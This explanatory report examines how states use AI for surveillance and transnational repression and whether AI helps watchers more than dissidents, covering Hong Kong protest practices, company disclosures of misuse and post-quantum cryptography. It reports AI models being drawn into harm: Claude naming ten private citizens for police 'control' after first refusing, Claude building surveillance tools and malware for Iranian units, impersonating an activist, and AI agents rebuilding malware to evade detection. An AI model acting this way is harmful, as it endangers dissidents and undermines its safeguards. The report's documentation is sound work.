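The groups also planned for arrests. Some members shared their live location, while others sent regular messages or scheduled one that would go out unless they cancelled it. If someone disappeared, the rest arranged a lawyer, removed that person from the chat and deleted the chat's messages. Albrecht and colleagues point out that deletion works only if the seized phone still receives the request, which becomes less likely as the police learn about the practice. Sharing locations was also dangerous, because the police could use an arrested member's phone to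 find the others.

Huge crowds overloaded Hong Kong's mobile network, though the city never shut down the internet. People then switched to text messages and hand signals. A cutting motion with two fingers meant the front line needed scissors.

Eleven interviewees can't represent a movement of hundreds of thousands. The researchers approached more than sixty people, and those who refused may have been the most careful. Still, the interviews are a useful corrective to the download figures, because the interviewees described what they did when their safety depended on it.

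### Meeting without phones

If the newspaper's members meet in an apartment and leave their phones behind, no one can intercept a message or record that their phones were in the same place. But the police can still watch the street. Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from stored photographs, which lets one officer check more faces in an evening than a team of detectives could without it.

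Face recognition becomes less reliable as the police search more photographs. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and a camera films 200 people entering a large building. Checking them against 50 known suspects takes 10,000 comparisons and will probably produce no false matches. Checking them against identity photographs of all the city's million residents takes 200 million comparisons and would produce about 200 false matches, an average of one for each person filmed. Software with a false-match rate a hundred times lower would produce about two.

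Better software helps the police more in recognizing faces than in attacking a well-run mixnet, because an uncovered face in a clear picture identifies someone. Masks hide part of the face. Hong Kong banned them at protests in October 2019, and protesters defied the ban. A ban gives the police a reason to stop masked people whom cameras can't identify.

Recognising people on camera can show where they were, but not what they were doing. A camera might show that the editor and the printer went into the same building on four evenings, but their neighbours and guests at a birthday party went in too. At a march of 100,000 people, a match shows only that a person was there, although some governments would punish that alone.

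The police can also identify members by their phones' silence. Suppose 2% of the city's million phones are silent on any given evening. Twenty more would not stand out among those 20,000. But if an informer supplies the dates of four meetings, the police can look for phones that were silent on all of them. If phones went silent at random, this list would probably include no innocent person's phone. In reality, it would include some people who often switch their phones off, and members of a choir that rehearses with phones off on the same evenings. The police could discount the people who often switch off by checking other dates, but that check would not clear the choir members.

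Carrying messages by hand leaves the fewest electronic traces but takes the longest. If the courier needs half an hour to reach each of the other nineteen members, delivering a message to everyone takes nine and a half hours, and collecting their answers takes just as long. The courier also learns where every member is, so arresting the courier could expose the whole group. Moby, a mesh system for internet blackouts, avoids relying on a single courier by passing messages between the phones of people who happen to pass each other. According to *FoSAM*, Moby's designers planned for delivery over several days or weeks.

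A monthly newspaper can tolerate the delays of offline communication. Its editor and printer could plan an issue in person in one afternoon, without sending any messages. Protesters in Hong Kong had seconds to react when the police moved, so they put up with infiltrated chat groups because anything slower would have been useless. If the columnist flees abroad, she can't attend meetings in an apartment and will be out of Bluetooth range, so the group will have to trust a traveller to carry messages or go back to the internet.

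## What have states done with AI so far?

If the newspaper's columnist flees abroad, the police can no longer knock on her door, but they can still watch what she does online. ECNL (2026), a European civil-society organisation, writes that geography once limited how far governments could pursue their critics, but digital technology now lets them do so quickly and on a much larger scale.

The most detailed public evidence of how governments use AI for surveillance comes from companies that sell it. Anthropic found that government-linked operators and commercial surveillance firms used Claude for surveillance between January and July 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. Both companies could see what these users asked for, whereas outside investigators usually have to rely on leaks, infected phones or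 court files.

These cases help show whether AI changes whom governments catch or only the resources needed to catch them. The answer depends largely on where the data came from, since a model can analyse only what somebody has collected.

### Public posts

In one Chinese case, a single operator ran what was probably an intelligence desk for religious affairs. The operator used Claude to translate and summarise material in several languages and to write files on Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each file had to list the target's China-related activities, any scandals, and anything officials could use as leverage. The targets included private citizens as well as senior clergy.

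According to Anthropic, this unit once had many teams of analysts but is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. If "thousands" means 3,000, the office finishes about 140 every working day. One person would have less than four minutes to check each file in an eight-hour day, and five people sharing the work would have about 17 minutes per file. That leaves little time to notice when Claude confuses two people with the same name. Nobody outside the office knows how accurate the files are.

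An Iranian security organisation with seven departments used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. An analyst could have done the same job without Claude, but reading the tweets at a rate of one every ten seconds would have taken about 430 hours, or eleven weeks of full-time work.

Naming an account also achieves less than naming its owner, as the deanonymization experiments tried to do. Anthropic doesn't say whether the analysis revealed who ran any of the 39 accounts, or whether the organisation already knew about them. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, about 17 a day, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those profiles involved AI.

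A Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and civil-society groups abroad. The bureau also asked for details of overseas events, including the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Organisers usually publish such details because they can't draw a crowd without telling people where to go. A small group, such as the twenty people behind an underground newspaper, can keep its meetings private.

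### Monitored groups

Another China-based operation collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to find and recruit Uyghurs in Syria. Its main targets were armed Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army and that China designates as terrorists. The operator also tracked Uyghur journalists in other countries and planned a campaign to discredit them.

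The operator used separate tools to collect the messages, then had Claude link each person's accounts across platforms and pick out people who might be vulnerable, including those who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in the cause. The operator then wrote to people who might have access to the armed units and offered payment for information. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone accepted.

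The messages most likely came from an account inside each group. Keeping sensitive plans out of large chats, as Hong Kong's protesters did, would not have helped here. The operator was looking for unhappy people, and people mention debts and family troubles in chats where they would never discuss a plan. One analyst could always have found such remarks in a single group, but searching more than a hundred groups in a foreign language would have taken a team.

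The operator looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Only someone working with the Chinese police could use that information. *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate* (Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues, 2026), written for Canada's refugee board, describes threats against relatives in China as a specific feature of how Beijing monitors people overseas. AI can help find the relatives, but an officer still has to visit them.

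An Iranian software developer who worked on state systems used Claude to build tools for analysing a private Telegram group of 244 members, including the connections between them. This is the documented case closest to the newspaper's situation. The developer had a copy of the chat from that same day, so somebody had already got into the group or a member's phone. Ordinary software can count who replies to whom among the group's 29,646 possible pairs, and a language model can also work out what they are talking about.

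AI can also impersonate someone the group trusts. In the clearest example in Anthropic's report, users linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise it wasn't him. The People's Mojahedin is not a government, but police who took over a dissident's account could try the same thing.

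### Phone company and police records

A consultant built Mali's interception system, Lakana 360, to cover about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can compile a dossier on any phone number, flag people who use encryption or a VPN, infer secret meetings, detect when people on a watchlist enter a chosen area, and match people against the national biometric registry.

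Lakana 360 recognises voices across SIM cards, which would undermine the common precaution of switching cards. If the newspaper's printer bought a new card, the first call on it might link it to the old one. Flagging VPN users puts people under suspicion for trying to protect themselves. But if "encryption" includes WhatsApp, the list of flagged users would probably be too long to be much use.

Anthropic doesn't report how well any of these features work. Suppose the software that infers secret meetings wrongly flags one SIM card in 10,000 each day. That would produce about 2,500 false alarms a day, far more than officers could investigate by hand. Lakana 360 could write a dossier for each alarm, so an officer could dismiss many of them in a minute or two each. But the dossiers would draw on much the same records as the alarms, so they would contain some of the same mistakes.

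Malian law requires a court order before anyone can disclose certain surveillance records, but the consultant designed the platform to avoid that requirement. Officers can request a dossier without showing a court order, which gives courts no chance to refuse, and the system can keep the data indefinitely.

Claude helped design and write the software but did not analyse the intercepted calls. Mali is probably the strongest case for the view that AI changes who is at risk, because a security service that might not have been able to assemble a team of engineers can now search nearly everyone with a phone. A richer government could have bought a similar system without AI.

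Other projects may not have got past planning. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". According to a CNN story carried by KION, the tool would analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. Another user wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan social networks for political, ethnic and religious content. OpenAI could not verify that any Chinese agency had used the probe.

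The Iranian developer who analysed the Telegram group also designed parts of a system that combined licence-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Such a system could still detect members who leave their phones at home to avoid location records but drive to the meeting, as could cameras with face recognition.

### Malicious software

A provincial Iranian unit based in Qom used Claude to build a Firefox browser extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times. The extension secretly collected the identities of social-media users, and a member of the unit used it on a large scale. The unit also built a fake national identity page and a tool that linked phone numbers to people. It fed its findings into a central system called Arman, where each person's file had a tab labelled "action" and listed their beliefs, criminal record and social-media accounts.

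Another Iranian operator used Claude to create web pages that seemed to offer tools for getting around censorship but were designed to deliver malware to visitors in Iran. One program recorded what people typed in Telegram on a computer, so encrypting the messages would not have helped. Anthropic found that the operator used Claude to build and test the software, not to run live attacks. It doesn't link the operator to a particular agency or say how many people, if any, the software infected.

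Governments also continue to hack activists' phones with no known help from language models. In *Counterintelligence for civil society*, Citizen Lab reports that it and the digital-rights group SHARE Foundation confirmed a Pegasus spyware infection on the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement.

### Whether anyone broke an anonymity network

None of the surveillance cases that Anthropic or OpenAI describes relied on breaking Tor, a mixnet or any other anonymity network. The closest is a "messenger de-anonymizer" that the Qom unit built. Anthropic doesn't explain how it worked, but lists it beside the tool for linking phone numbers to people, so it probably identified the owners of chat accounts. Mali's platform flags people who use VPNs, which it can do without knowing what they use the VPNs for.

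This fits the technical evidence that analysing encrypted traffic works better against a few suspects than against a whole population. But it is weak evidence that states can't break these networks, because the best attacks on Tor use small, specialised neural networks. A government could train these itself, and a company that sells chatbots would not see them running.

The cases show that agencies often had an easier route. They could read what people posted, join their groups, take records from phone companies or trick people into installing software. A mixnet would have hidden whom the Uyghurs in Syria were writing to, but not what they wrote in a group that the operator was already reading.

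### Familiar targets and unfamiliar people

Comments by Ben Nimmo, principal investigator at OpenAI, lend some support to Jacob Klein's view that AI makes surveillance cheaper without changing its targets. He told CNN that China's surveillance began long before AI and that officials now hope to use AI to "get a little bit better", KION reports. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, goes further, writing that generative AI has given the largest autocracies a "qualitative leap" in control.

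The Citizen Lab researchers' account lies somewhere between these views. Besides the savings on skilled staff, Pundyk and colleagues identify three changes, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*:

- AI can combine scattered public information to reconstruct people's networks, guess their politics, locate them and find their weaknesses.
- Agencies can build it into routines, so that a few employees oversee a constant flow of reports.
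- The results can support physical surveillance, coercion, the recruitment of informers and efforts to disrupt civil-society groups.

Klein's claim holds up well for communities, but less well for the individuals within them. Intelligence agencies have long kept files on people as prominent as cardinals, but files on ordinary parishioners may be new. In another Chinese case, a police academy student obtained guidance from Claude that named ten private citizens for "control", which covered close monitoring, coercive questioning and stopping people from petitioning the authorities.

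Even that case doesn't prove that AI found anybody new, because the names may have come from the police's own files. The Syrian operation is better evidence, because Claude assessed how approachable people were from what they had written, and the operator probably knew little about most of them beforehand. But the operator was choosing whom to recruit, not discovering a hidden group. No public case clearly shows AI leading police to a dissident they would otherwise have missed.

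Cheaper analysis doesn't always lead agencies to employ fewer people. The ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement wrote reports on what officials called "cyber special operations", which involved harassing and discrediting critics. According to one report, 300 people worked on them in a single province. OpenAI concluded that the whole effort employed at least hundreds of people alongside AI models. A well-funded agency may use the time AI saves to pursue more people, and lower costs may lead agencies with small budgets to attempt surveillance for the first time.

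More activity doesn't necessarily bring results. In one update, the user wrote that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. Unlike a post, a dossier can do harm even if only one official reads it.

Leaked or seized case files could settle whether AI is changing who gets caught, if they recorded how each person first came to the police's attention. It would be if more of the people detained had been picked out by an automated search, with no previous file and no informer naming them. If the files mostly contained the same people as before, AI would mainly be saving money. The number of officers working on the cases would also matter, since a bigger police force would catch more people without any new software.

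### What happened to the targets

The user in the Chinese case described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. OpenAI doesn't say how the police identified her or whether AI was involved. The user also claimed that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States, and that some critics had posted less or stopped after harassment.

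These claims come from status reports, whose writers have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors. OpenAI found public traces of some of the activities. In 2023, for example, fake obituaries and pictures of a gravestone spread online for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Other claims concerned offline events that the company had no way to check. Several of the accounts the user claimed to have attacked were still active at the end of November 2025, though one was restricted.

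*The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (Schenkkan, 2025) draws on records kept by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights. Freedom House counts direct physical incidents, such as arrests and assaults, which are easier to count than fear. It recorded 1,219 of them by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, or about 110 a year. Most of that period came before chatbots, so the figures can't be used to measure AI's effect, but researchers can compare later years with them.

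Such a comparison would still miss much of the harm. In earlier interviews with people who had faced digital threats from abroad, Pundyk and colleagues found that many became isolated, censored themselves or withdrew from activism. If the columnist stops writing because an officer visited her mother, the newspaper loses her without an arrest. Harrison and Wisniak note that abuses involving AI are extremely hard to document because so much of the activity is hidden.

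The companies' evidence also has gaps. Each can see only its own service, and neither knows how typical its cases are. Anthropic had high confidence that the two Iranian units were connected to domestic security agencies, but only low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security. Outside evidence supports one of the other cases, in which a company apparently based in Israel and Singapore used Claude to build a platform for profiling social-media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform closely resembled one in a leaked brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023.

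The user in the Chinese case also described systematically using local models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, which neither company can monitor. The published cases may therefore be better evidence about agencies that were careless or had no good alternative than about the most capable ones.

### Refusals and bans as a defence

AI companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests and can ban the people who make them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds two refusals to those in the earlier reports. The outcomes varied widely:

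| What the user wanted | What the model or company did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister | ChatGPT refused to help plan it | The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT |
| Insults aimed at the exiled dissident known as "Teacher Li" | ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks | The company banned the accounts |
| A system to monitor "key persons" on social media | ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it | The company banned the accounts |
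| Help with recruiting informers in Syria | Claude refused covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas | Claude helped with other parts of the operation before the ban |
| Guidance on whom to "control" in China | Claude refused at first | Claude later named ten people |
| Surveillance software for Iranian security units | Claude refused explicit profiling and propaganda | Claude built many of the tools before the ban |
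| A commercial profiling platform for Iran and the Gulf | The company banned the account at the pilot stage | The company found no sign that the later stages had reached real targets |
| A national interception platform for Mali | The company banned the account | The platform kept running on local models |

Refusals worked best when the request made the harm obvious. In the fake circumvention tools case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent during the rest of the work. A request for software is harder to judge than one for an interrogation script, because a police database needs much the same code as a hospital database. Stricter refusals would stop more surveillance tools but also turn away more programmers doing ordinary work.

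The effect of a ban depends heavily on its timing. The company behind the Gulf platform lost access to Claude while it was still testing its system, but Mali's consultant had already produced software that could run without it.

Banned users can also switch to other models. Klein told Axios that some had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement made Claude too inconvenient. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already found that a growing number of malicious users seemed to be combining several companies' models. A ban can still hinder them for as long as the replacement is worse.

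Pundyk and colleagues want companies that discover an operation to report it in a standard form, preserve the evidence and notify the communities affected. The preserved evidence might help victims prove who was responsible. As of 8 November 2026, the site anoni.net, which summarised these proposals, had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind or xAI.

Google and Apple already warn their users about government attacks, but this is harder for an AI company. The people in a dossier may never have used the AI service that helped write it, so the company may have no way to contact them. Pundyk and colleagues therefore suggest warning whole communities in languages they understand. A warning that somebody was searching their messages for people with relatives in Xinjiang could have helped members of the monitored WhatsApp groups, even if it named nobody.

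## Would more capable AI help the watchers more than the watched?

Mali's interception platform kept running after its builder lost access to Claude, and its operators can replace their local models as better ones come out. The underground newspaper's members can use better models too. Which side gains more depends on what the new models can do, because software that reads phone records cheaply helps the police differently from software that breaks into phones.

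### Cheaper analysis, better inference and new access

The automated test of the city's phone records flagged 18 of the newspaper's 20 members and about 5,000 innocent people. If AI only makes the test cheaper, the police can run it every night, but the list of suspects will be no more accurate. If a better model cuts the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, the list shrinks to about 518 people, and the share of them who are members rises from 0.4% to about 3.5%. If AI helps the police copy the editor's phone, they can read the members' names in the group chat and don't need the test.

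Researchers have measured the first two effects, cheaper analysis and better inference. Lermen and colleagues reduced the cost of investigating a profile to a few dollars. Mavroudis and Elahi found that a larger model chose correctly between two possible senders 88% of the time, compared with about 81% for a smaller one given the same amount of simulated mixnet traffic. But conventional statistics did as well as neural networks on some Telegram and Nym traffic.

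The evidence on new access is mostly individual cases and forecasts. One exception is an experiment that Lermen and colleagues cite, in which AI agents compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets from public information. People then clicked on links in the agents' deceptive emails about as often as on links in emails written by human experts. Many break-ins start with a click, though a click doesn't always give an attacker control of a device.

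### Records that wait for better models

Anna's message has to stay safe for as long as anyone keeps a record of it. The police can reanalyze that record with every new model, but Anna can't go back and add cover traffic to the evening in 2026 when she sent the message.

Better machine learning has already made it easier to identify people from phone records. Creţu and colleagues' neural network picked out the right person about half the time in coded records where the best method from 2014 almost always failed. An operator that kept such records in 2014 because nobody could identify the customers could no longer assume this eight years later.

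Call records take up little space. If each of Mali's 25 million SIM cards produced 20 records a day, at 200 bytes each, a year of them would take up about 36 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Encrypted traffic that a government hopes to decrypt later takes far more space, because the government has to record the data itself. Someone who runs Nym's mixnet all day sends about 4 terabytes a year. Most of that is dummy packets if she only writes text messages, but an observer can't tell which packets are worth keeping.

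Old records lose some of their value. Creţu and colleagues' software was right less than half as often when 20 weeks separated the two sets of records. The route of a march is no longer secret once the march begins. But past membership in a banned group can endanger someone for decades, and a contact graph from 2026 will still show who knew whom.

### One exposed member

A group's risk grows with its size. If each of 12 members has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that the police expose at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

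| Chance of exposure for each member | Group of 5 | Group of 12 | Group of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 88% |

A modest improvement in surveillance can therefore greatly increase a group's risk. If better AI raises each member's risk from 1% to 5%, a group of 12 goes from probably being safe to having almost even odds of losing someone. To keep the group's risk below 10% for the newspaper's 20 members, each member's risk would have to stay at or below about 0.5%.

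Members' real risks are neither equal nor independent. If eleven careful members each have a 1% risk and the twelfth has a 49% risk, the average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 54%. The police can also choose their targets, and AI could help them find the careless member.

Shared software has a different effect. If all 12 use the same messaging app and the only danger is a 5% chance that the police find a flaw in it, the chance that anyone is exposed is just 5%, but the flaw would expose all 12.

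The damage from one exposure depends on what that person knows. The editor's phone may contain the whole group chat, while the printer may know only the courier. The calculation gives the chance that the police identify a first member, and they would still have to find the others from there.

### Changing habits and chasing false leads

Twelve people can agree on a new routine in an afternoon, while a police force may need months to buy and test new software. The Tor experiments show how much that delay can matter. The best fingerprinting attack missed far more visits when the pages had changed and nobody had retrained it.

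The watched group's advantage shrinks if the attacker's software adapts by itself. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator who used AI agents to check whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, to modify and rebuild it until they no longer did. Security companies used to slow such attackers down by publishing ways to detect their tools, which then took weeks to rework. In this case, most of the work fell to the defenders.

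A sudden change of routine can also be a clue, and some habits, such as whom people call, are hard to change.

False leads give the group more lasting protection. If an officer needs two hours to investigate each of the 5,000 innocent people on the list, the work will take 10,000 hours, or about five years. If AI cuts this to six minutes each, the officer can finish in about three months. But even if the check clears 90% of the innocent people and none of the members, about 500 innocent people will remain on the list, or 28 for every member.

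AI can't make the next step nearly as easy. Officers have to search homes, question people and hold them somewhere, and arresting the wrong person may warn the newspaper that the police are looking. These difficulties won't do much to hold back a government willing to detain all 500.

### Flaws in phones and browsers

As the Pegasus cases showed, spyware on Anna's or Boris's phone can copy their messages without breaking any encryption. A mixnet might still hide a message's route, but the police would already know what it said and whom it was for. Tor has the same weakness, because a website that exploits a browser flaw to run its own code may be able to make the visitor's computer reveal its real address.

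AI has become good at finding such flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit them on its own. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its Astra model's cybersecurity ability at a "critical" level. OpenAI said it would initially limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

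This gives defenders a head start if the testers include the people who maintain the software that dissidents use. Large browser and phone companies are more likely to get early access than the volunteers behind a small mesh app. Tor Browser is built on Firefox, a larger project, so it can adopt Firefox's fixes, but it also inherits Firefox's flaws. For the October release, the Tor Browser team reviewed more than 270 issues involving Firefox changes that could have harmed Tor Browser users' privacy or security (duncan, 2026, *New Release*).

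A patch protects only the phones that install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic says criminals now use AI to race to exploit newly patched flaws. If each of a group's 12 members has an 80% chance of updating within a week, the chance that all 12 will is about 7%. People whose phones no longer get updates stay exposed however quickly developers fix flaws.

The case of the Russian-speaking operator shows what such access can achieve. According to Anthropic, the operator's tools included iPhone exploits and Android surveillance software. At three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, the operator redirected guests to pages meant to infect their devices. The operator also linked extra devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts, so that their conversations could be copied without breaking the encryption, and the operator kept the messages from showing as read. At least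 two of the people targeted this way were former senior Ukrainian officials.

The targets were mostly connected to governments, diplomacy and the arms industry, but the same methods would work on an exiled columnist in a hotel. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the attempts succeeded, or how many would have succeeded without AI.

Official warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks are forecasts. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a body of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as saying that "The timeline is not years, it is months". In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell the tools that a worried organisation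 would buy. Their letter was about hospitals and water plants, which have security staff that most dissident groups lack.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the same letter says AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Over many years, that could favour the watched if developers remove old flaws faster than they introduce new ones, but in the meantime a government needs only one flaw that works on one member's phone.

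### The December cryptography announcement

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies didn't name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

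Three days earlier, the NSA (2026), the American agency that both intercepts foreign communications and advises on protecting American ones, had urged operators of national security systems to move to those standards faster. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the algorithms the agency told operators to check for that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Two phones can use such a curve to agree on a secret key even while someone records everything they send.

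Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, then reported that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was broken. He explained that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, and thought the discovery almost certainly didn't expose systems in use.

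If Valsorda is right, old conversations are the main concern for dissidents, because updating an app doesn't protect a recording that a government already has. Valsorda warns that recorded connections without post-quantum protection "might be retroactively compromised much sooner than anticipated". Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, points out that another 256-bit curve, Curve25519, was long the default in Signal, WhatsApp and the major browsers.

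Much would depend on the cost of breaking each key. Valsorda suggests that the attack may be barely practical for now and that only a few organisations could afford it. Signal changes keys as two people reply to each other, so if breaking each key cost $10,000, reading 1,000 exchanges from an old conversation could cost about $10 million. A rich government might pay that to read a spy's messages, but would be unlikely to pay it to read those of a newspaper's printer. The protection would disappear if the attack became much cheaper.

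Decryption could reveal metadata as well as content. A phone's connection to a messenger's server is encrypted separately from the messages inside it, and breaking that outer layer could show which account a message was for. But attacks that rely on timing don't require decryption. Tor traffic comes in the same bursts whichever algorithm encrypts it, so stronger encryption won't stop website fingerprinting.

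The companies told the US government before telling the public, which is normal for a flaw this serious. For dissidents, though, it means that an agency that spies on foreign communications knew about the flaw before they did. Schneier also doubts that secrecy will last. He expects a halt to this kind of research at OpenAI to help for only a few months, until open-source models catch up.

### What Signal and Tor have changed

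Signal began adding post-quantum protection before this discovery. In 2023 it introduced a way to start conversations that combines Curve25519 with a post-quantum method, so an eavesdropper has to break both. In 2025 it announced a similar upgrade for the keys it keeps changing during a conversation. Conversations with these protections should remain unreadable even if Curve25519 is broken, but conversations recorded before 2023 don't have them.

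Signal's 2023 upgrade still used the older elliptic-curve cryptography to verify who was at the other end of a conversation. An attacker who could break that cryptography quickly enough might therefore impersonate Boris in a new conversation, which is a different danger from reading an old one. Neither upgrade prevents Signal's server from seeing which accounts receive messages.

Tor has more to replace, because a user's software agrees on a separate key with each of three relays. Since 2025, Tor has been able to use post-quantum encryption on the connection between two machines if both support it. This protects newly recorded traffic from the internet provider, but not from the guard's operator, who is at the end of that connection. The inner layers of encryption have relied on Curve25519. Tor's developers have published draft designs for a post-quantum replacement since 2016, but both users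 and relays must adopt a design before it protects anyone.

Someone who recorded Anna's traffic at her guard and later broke the inner layers of encryption could learn which site she had visited without having watched the other end of the connection. Mixnets face a similar problem, because the limit on what any model can learn from their traffic depends on the observer being unable to decrypt the packets, and Sphinx packets usually rely on elliptic curves too. Someone who could decrypt old packets could follow them from one mix to the next.

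Post-quantum methods aren't certain to stay secure either. Schneier was at first surprised by the NSA's advice because these methods are newer and fewer people have tried to break them. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate results on the mathematics behind some of them. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) describes these results as theoretical because they matter only at impractically large key sizes.

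### What defenders gain

AI can also find weaknesses in encryption before anyone depends on it. Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, but no working system was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at such work, because the world is replacing its old algorithms anyway. His optimism depends on some of the new algorithms withstanding these attacks.

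Developers can also prove that their code does what they intended. Google checked Signal's encryption code mathematically, according to *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news story whose headline adds that questions about security remain. Checking 560 kilobytes of code took 6.5 million lines of proof. At about 40 characters per line of code, that is more than 400 lines of proof for each line, which few teams would attempt by hand. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes in the code it covers, but it can't protect a phone that somebody has infected through another app.

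Models used to attack anonymity networks can also help designers tune them. Mavroudis and Elahi trained 44 models to compare ways of mixing messages. At the same average delay, the Poisson mixing that Nym uses leaked more information than methods that collect messages in batches. They also found that a mix that held back ten messages gave better privacy, with a shorter average delay, when it waited for 80 messages than when it waited for 70. These were simulations of a single mix without dummy traffic, so a live network might need different settings.

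Padding for Tor has less room to improve, if the small comparison that found two existing schemes close to the theoretical limit is right. A model could still help by placing the same number of dummy packets where they would confuse an attacker most. But attackers can retrain their software against the new padding, as they did with earlier schemes, and Tor can't change the padding in traffic that somebody has already recorded.

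The columnist could also run a model on her own laptop to check a draft for revealing details or disguise her style. But she would be testing her disguise against a weaker model than the police could use, since the one downloadable model in Desai and colleagues' peer-review test did far worse than the best commercial one. If the model on her laptop fails to identify her, she can't conclude that the police will fail too, let alone that a model released in 2028 will.

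### Limits on what anyone can collect

Rules that limit how long companies keep data reduce what every future model can learn from it. Suppose the newspaper's members meet monthly and leave the same patchy location records as before. A broker that deletes its data after a month can give the police records covering only one meeting, with a 26% chance that they show at least two members together. A broker that keeps data for two years can give them records covering 24 meetings, which raises the chance to over 99%.

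Deletion also limits attacks that need a long series of observations. In the mixnet example, an observer with 100 batches of each kind could not tell Boris from about 38 other people with a similar pattern, but an observer with 400 could identify him. Having to delete all records after the first 100 would prevent this, unless the observer kept a running total for each person. A deletion rule therefore has to cover the results of an analysis as well as the raw records.

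Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites counter scraping, the automated copying of their data, by limiting how quickly anyone can request user data, detecting automated collection and restricting bulk exports. If a site allowed each visitor 1,000 profiles a day, copying the 89,000 Hacker News accounts in their larger test would take one visitor about three months. The limit would barely affect an investigator interested in ten accounts. Such rules mainly protect people who are not yet suspected, and a government could avoid them by using many accounts or an old copy of the site.

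These limits also hinder people who investigate surveillance. The Belgian journalists exposed the trade in location data by obtaining a sample, and researchers who study networks of fake accounts need to collect posts in bulk. A site could exempt them, but it would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

The greatest weakness of legal limits is that a government can get around its own, as Mali's court-order rule shows. The American bill on location data would restrict purchases by the US government, but not by Egypt's or Hungary's. A foreign law can help most where foreign companies hold the data, for example by forbidding brokers to collect or sell it. Such a ban would not remove copies that buyers already have, or apply to the phone company in the dissidents' own country.

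A messaging service can protect its users from such a government more reliably by never collecting the data, because a court order can't make it hand over an address book it doesn't have. This is also one of the few protections that don't depend on how capable AI becomes. But it covers only the service's own records, and each member's phone company will still have a list of calls.
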